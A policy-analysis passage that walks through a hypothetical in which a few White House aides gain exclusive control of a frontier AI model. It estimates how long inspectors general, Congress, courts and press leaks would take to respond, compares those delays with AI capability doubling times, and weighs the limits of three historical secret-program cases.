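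Suppose one engineer complains to the Pentagon's inspector general on 9 March. The inspector general asks for the logs, and on 15 March the secretary forbids the inquiry on national security grounds. The inspector general must tell several committees by 14 April, and the secretary must give his reasons by 14 May. By then, 73 days after the order, some members of Congress would know that the secretary had blocked an inquiry and what reason he gave, but not what the aides had done. If the engineer stayed silent, the inspector general would probably never open an inquiry.

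The House could then subpoena records and witnesses, though a White House that resisted might delay them for years. It could also refuse to fund the program from 1 October, when the next fiscal year starts, 213 days after the order. The aides might still find the small sum they needed elsewhere.

Courts would act quickly if a suitable case reached them. Anthropic won its first order against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued. But the opposition politicians the aides were targeting wouldn't know they had grounds to sue, and the engineer could lose his clearance before he found a lawyer. Realistically, a judge could first act after a leak to the press, and in the surveillance program it took more than four years for the press to report a leak.

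A charter could change much more at the start of this scenario than at the end. If a keyholder outside the president's control had to approve any change in who could use the model, that person would learn of the order before it took effect and could block it. An outside auditor with automatic logs would see on 2 March that all but six accounts had closed. The order as written would never need another signature. Congress could make every restriction on access expire after 45 days unless someone outside the White House signed a renewal, similar to the requirement that gave Comey his chance.

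### How much AI changes in that time

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate.

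| Point in the hypothetical | Days after the order | Growth at 4.2 months per doubling | Growth at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary explains the blocked inquiry | 73 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| House can withhold new money | 213 | 3.2 times | 5.3 times |
| Next annual report to Congress | 365 | 7.2 times | 17 times |

These illustrations are rough because they assume that a trend measured mostly on software tasks will continue for another year. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models reached that level in spring 2026, so nobody has a reliable figure for the months since. Anthropic's own measure suggests progress hasn't stalled. In September, the company judged that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models for the ratings.

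A 29-month delay like the one in the surveillance program would allow about seven doublings at the slower rate. By the time someone like Comey refused, the aides would have gone through several generations of models, and overseers who had prepared to examine the first would face a quite different one.

Fast progress can also help overseers. If the order covered only one model, the aides' advantage would shrink as other developers caught up, perhaps within a few months. The most dangerous period would be the beginning, when the model was far ahead of anything the public had and hardly anyone knew about the order. A report that arrived after a year would miss all of that period. If the order also covered future models, however, it could renew the advantage indefinitely.

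Overseers could use AI to review records faster. A model might read six months of logs in an afternoon and pick out the requests about politicians, and a similar tool would have saved Helgerson's staff a good deal of time. But slow reading was rarely the main cause of delay in the historical cases. Faster software wouldn't have helped when Rockefeller had the information but no right to consult an expert, when Engel had to bargain for a tour, or when Bush could veto the ban on the CIA's techniques.

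Slow checks may well be tolerable with current models, since the government also moves slowly and six aides can do only limited damage in 73 days. They would be less tolerable with AI that could do the work of a large staff. Even then, some decisions would not need a faster check, since a board that meets every few weeks could keep up with large training runs. But changing who may use a finished model, or whose orders it follows, takes minutes, and the existing deadlines look far too long for those decisions.

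### What three known cases can't settle

All three programs eventually became public, which makes them a biased sample. The table can't include programs that are still secret, and their delays would be longer than any in it. It also misses improper plans that officials dropped in the first week because a lawyer objected, since these leave no scandal for a Senate committee to study. Checks may therefore work quickly more often than famous cases suggest, but nobody knows whether these dropped plans outnumber the programs that are still secret.

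The cases also aren't very independent of each other. The surveillance and detention programs began within months of each other under the same president, after the same attack, and relied on some of the same lawyers. The Manhattan Project took place during a war in which editors accepted censorship and most legislators accepted their leaders' assurances. In peacetime, a Congress controlled by the president's opponents would probably press harder, as the incoming House majority has promised to do.

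None of the three was clearly a case of capture either. Officials hid them mainly from enemies and critics, for purposes that many Americans supported at the time. COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign to disrupt domestic political groups, was closer to what critics of a national AI project fear. It began in 1956 and stayed hidden from the public until March 1971, when burglars broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed stolen files to newspapers.
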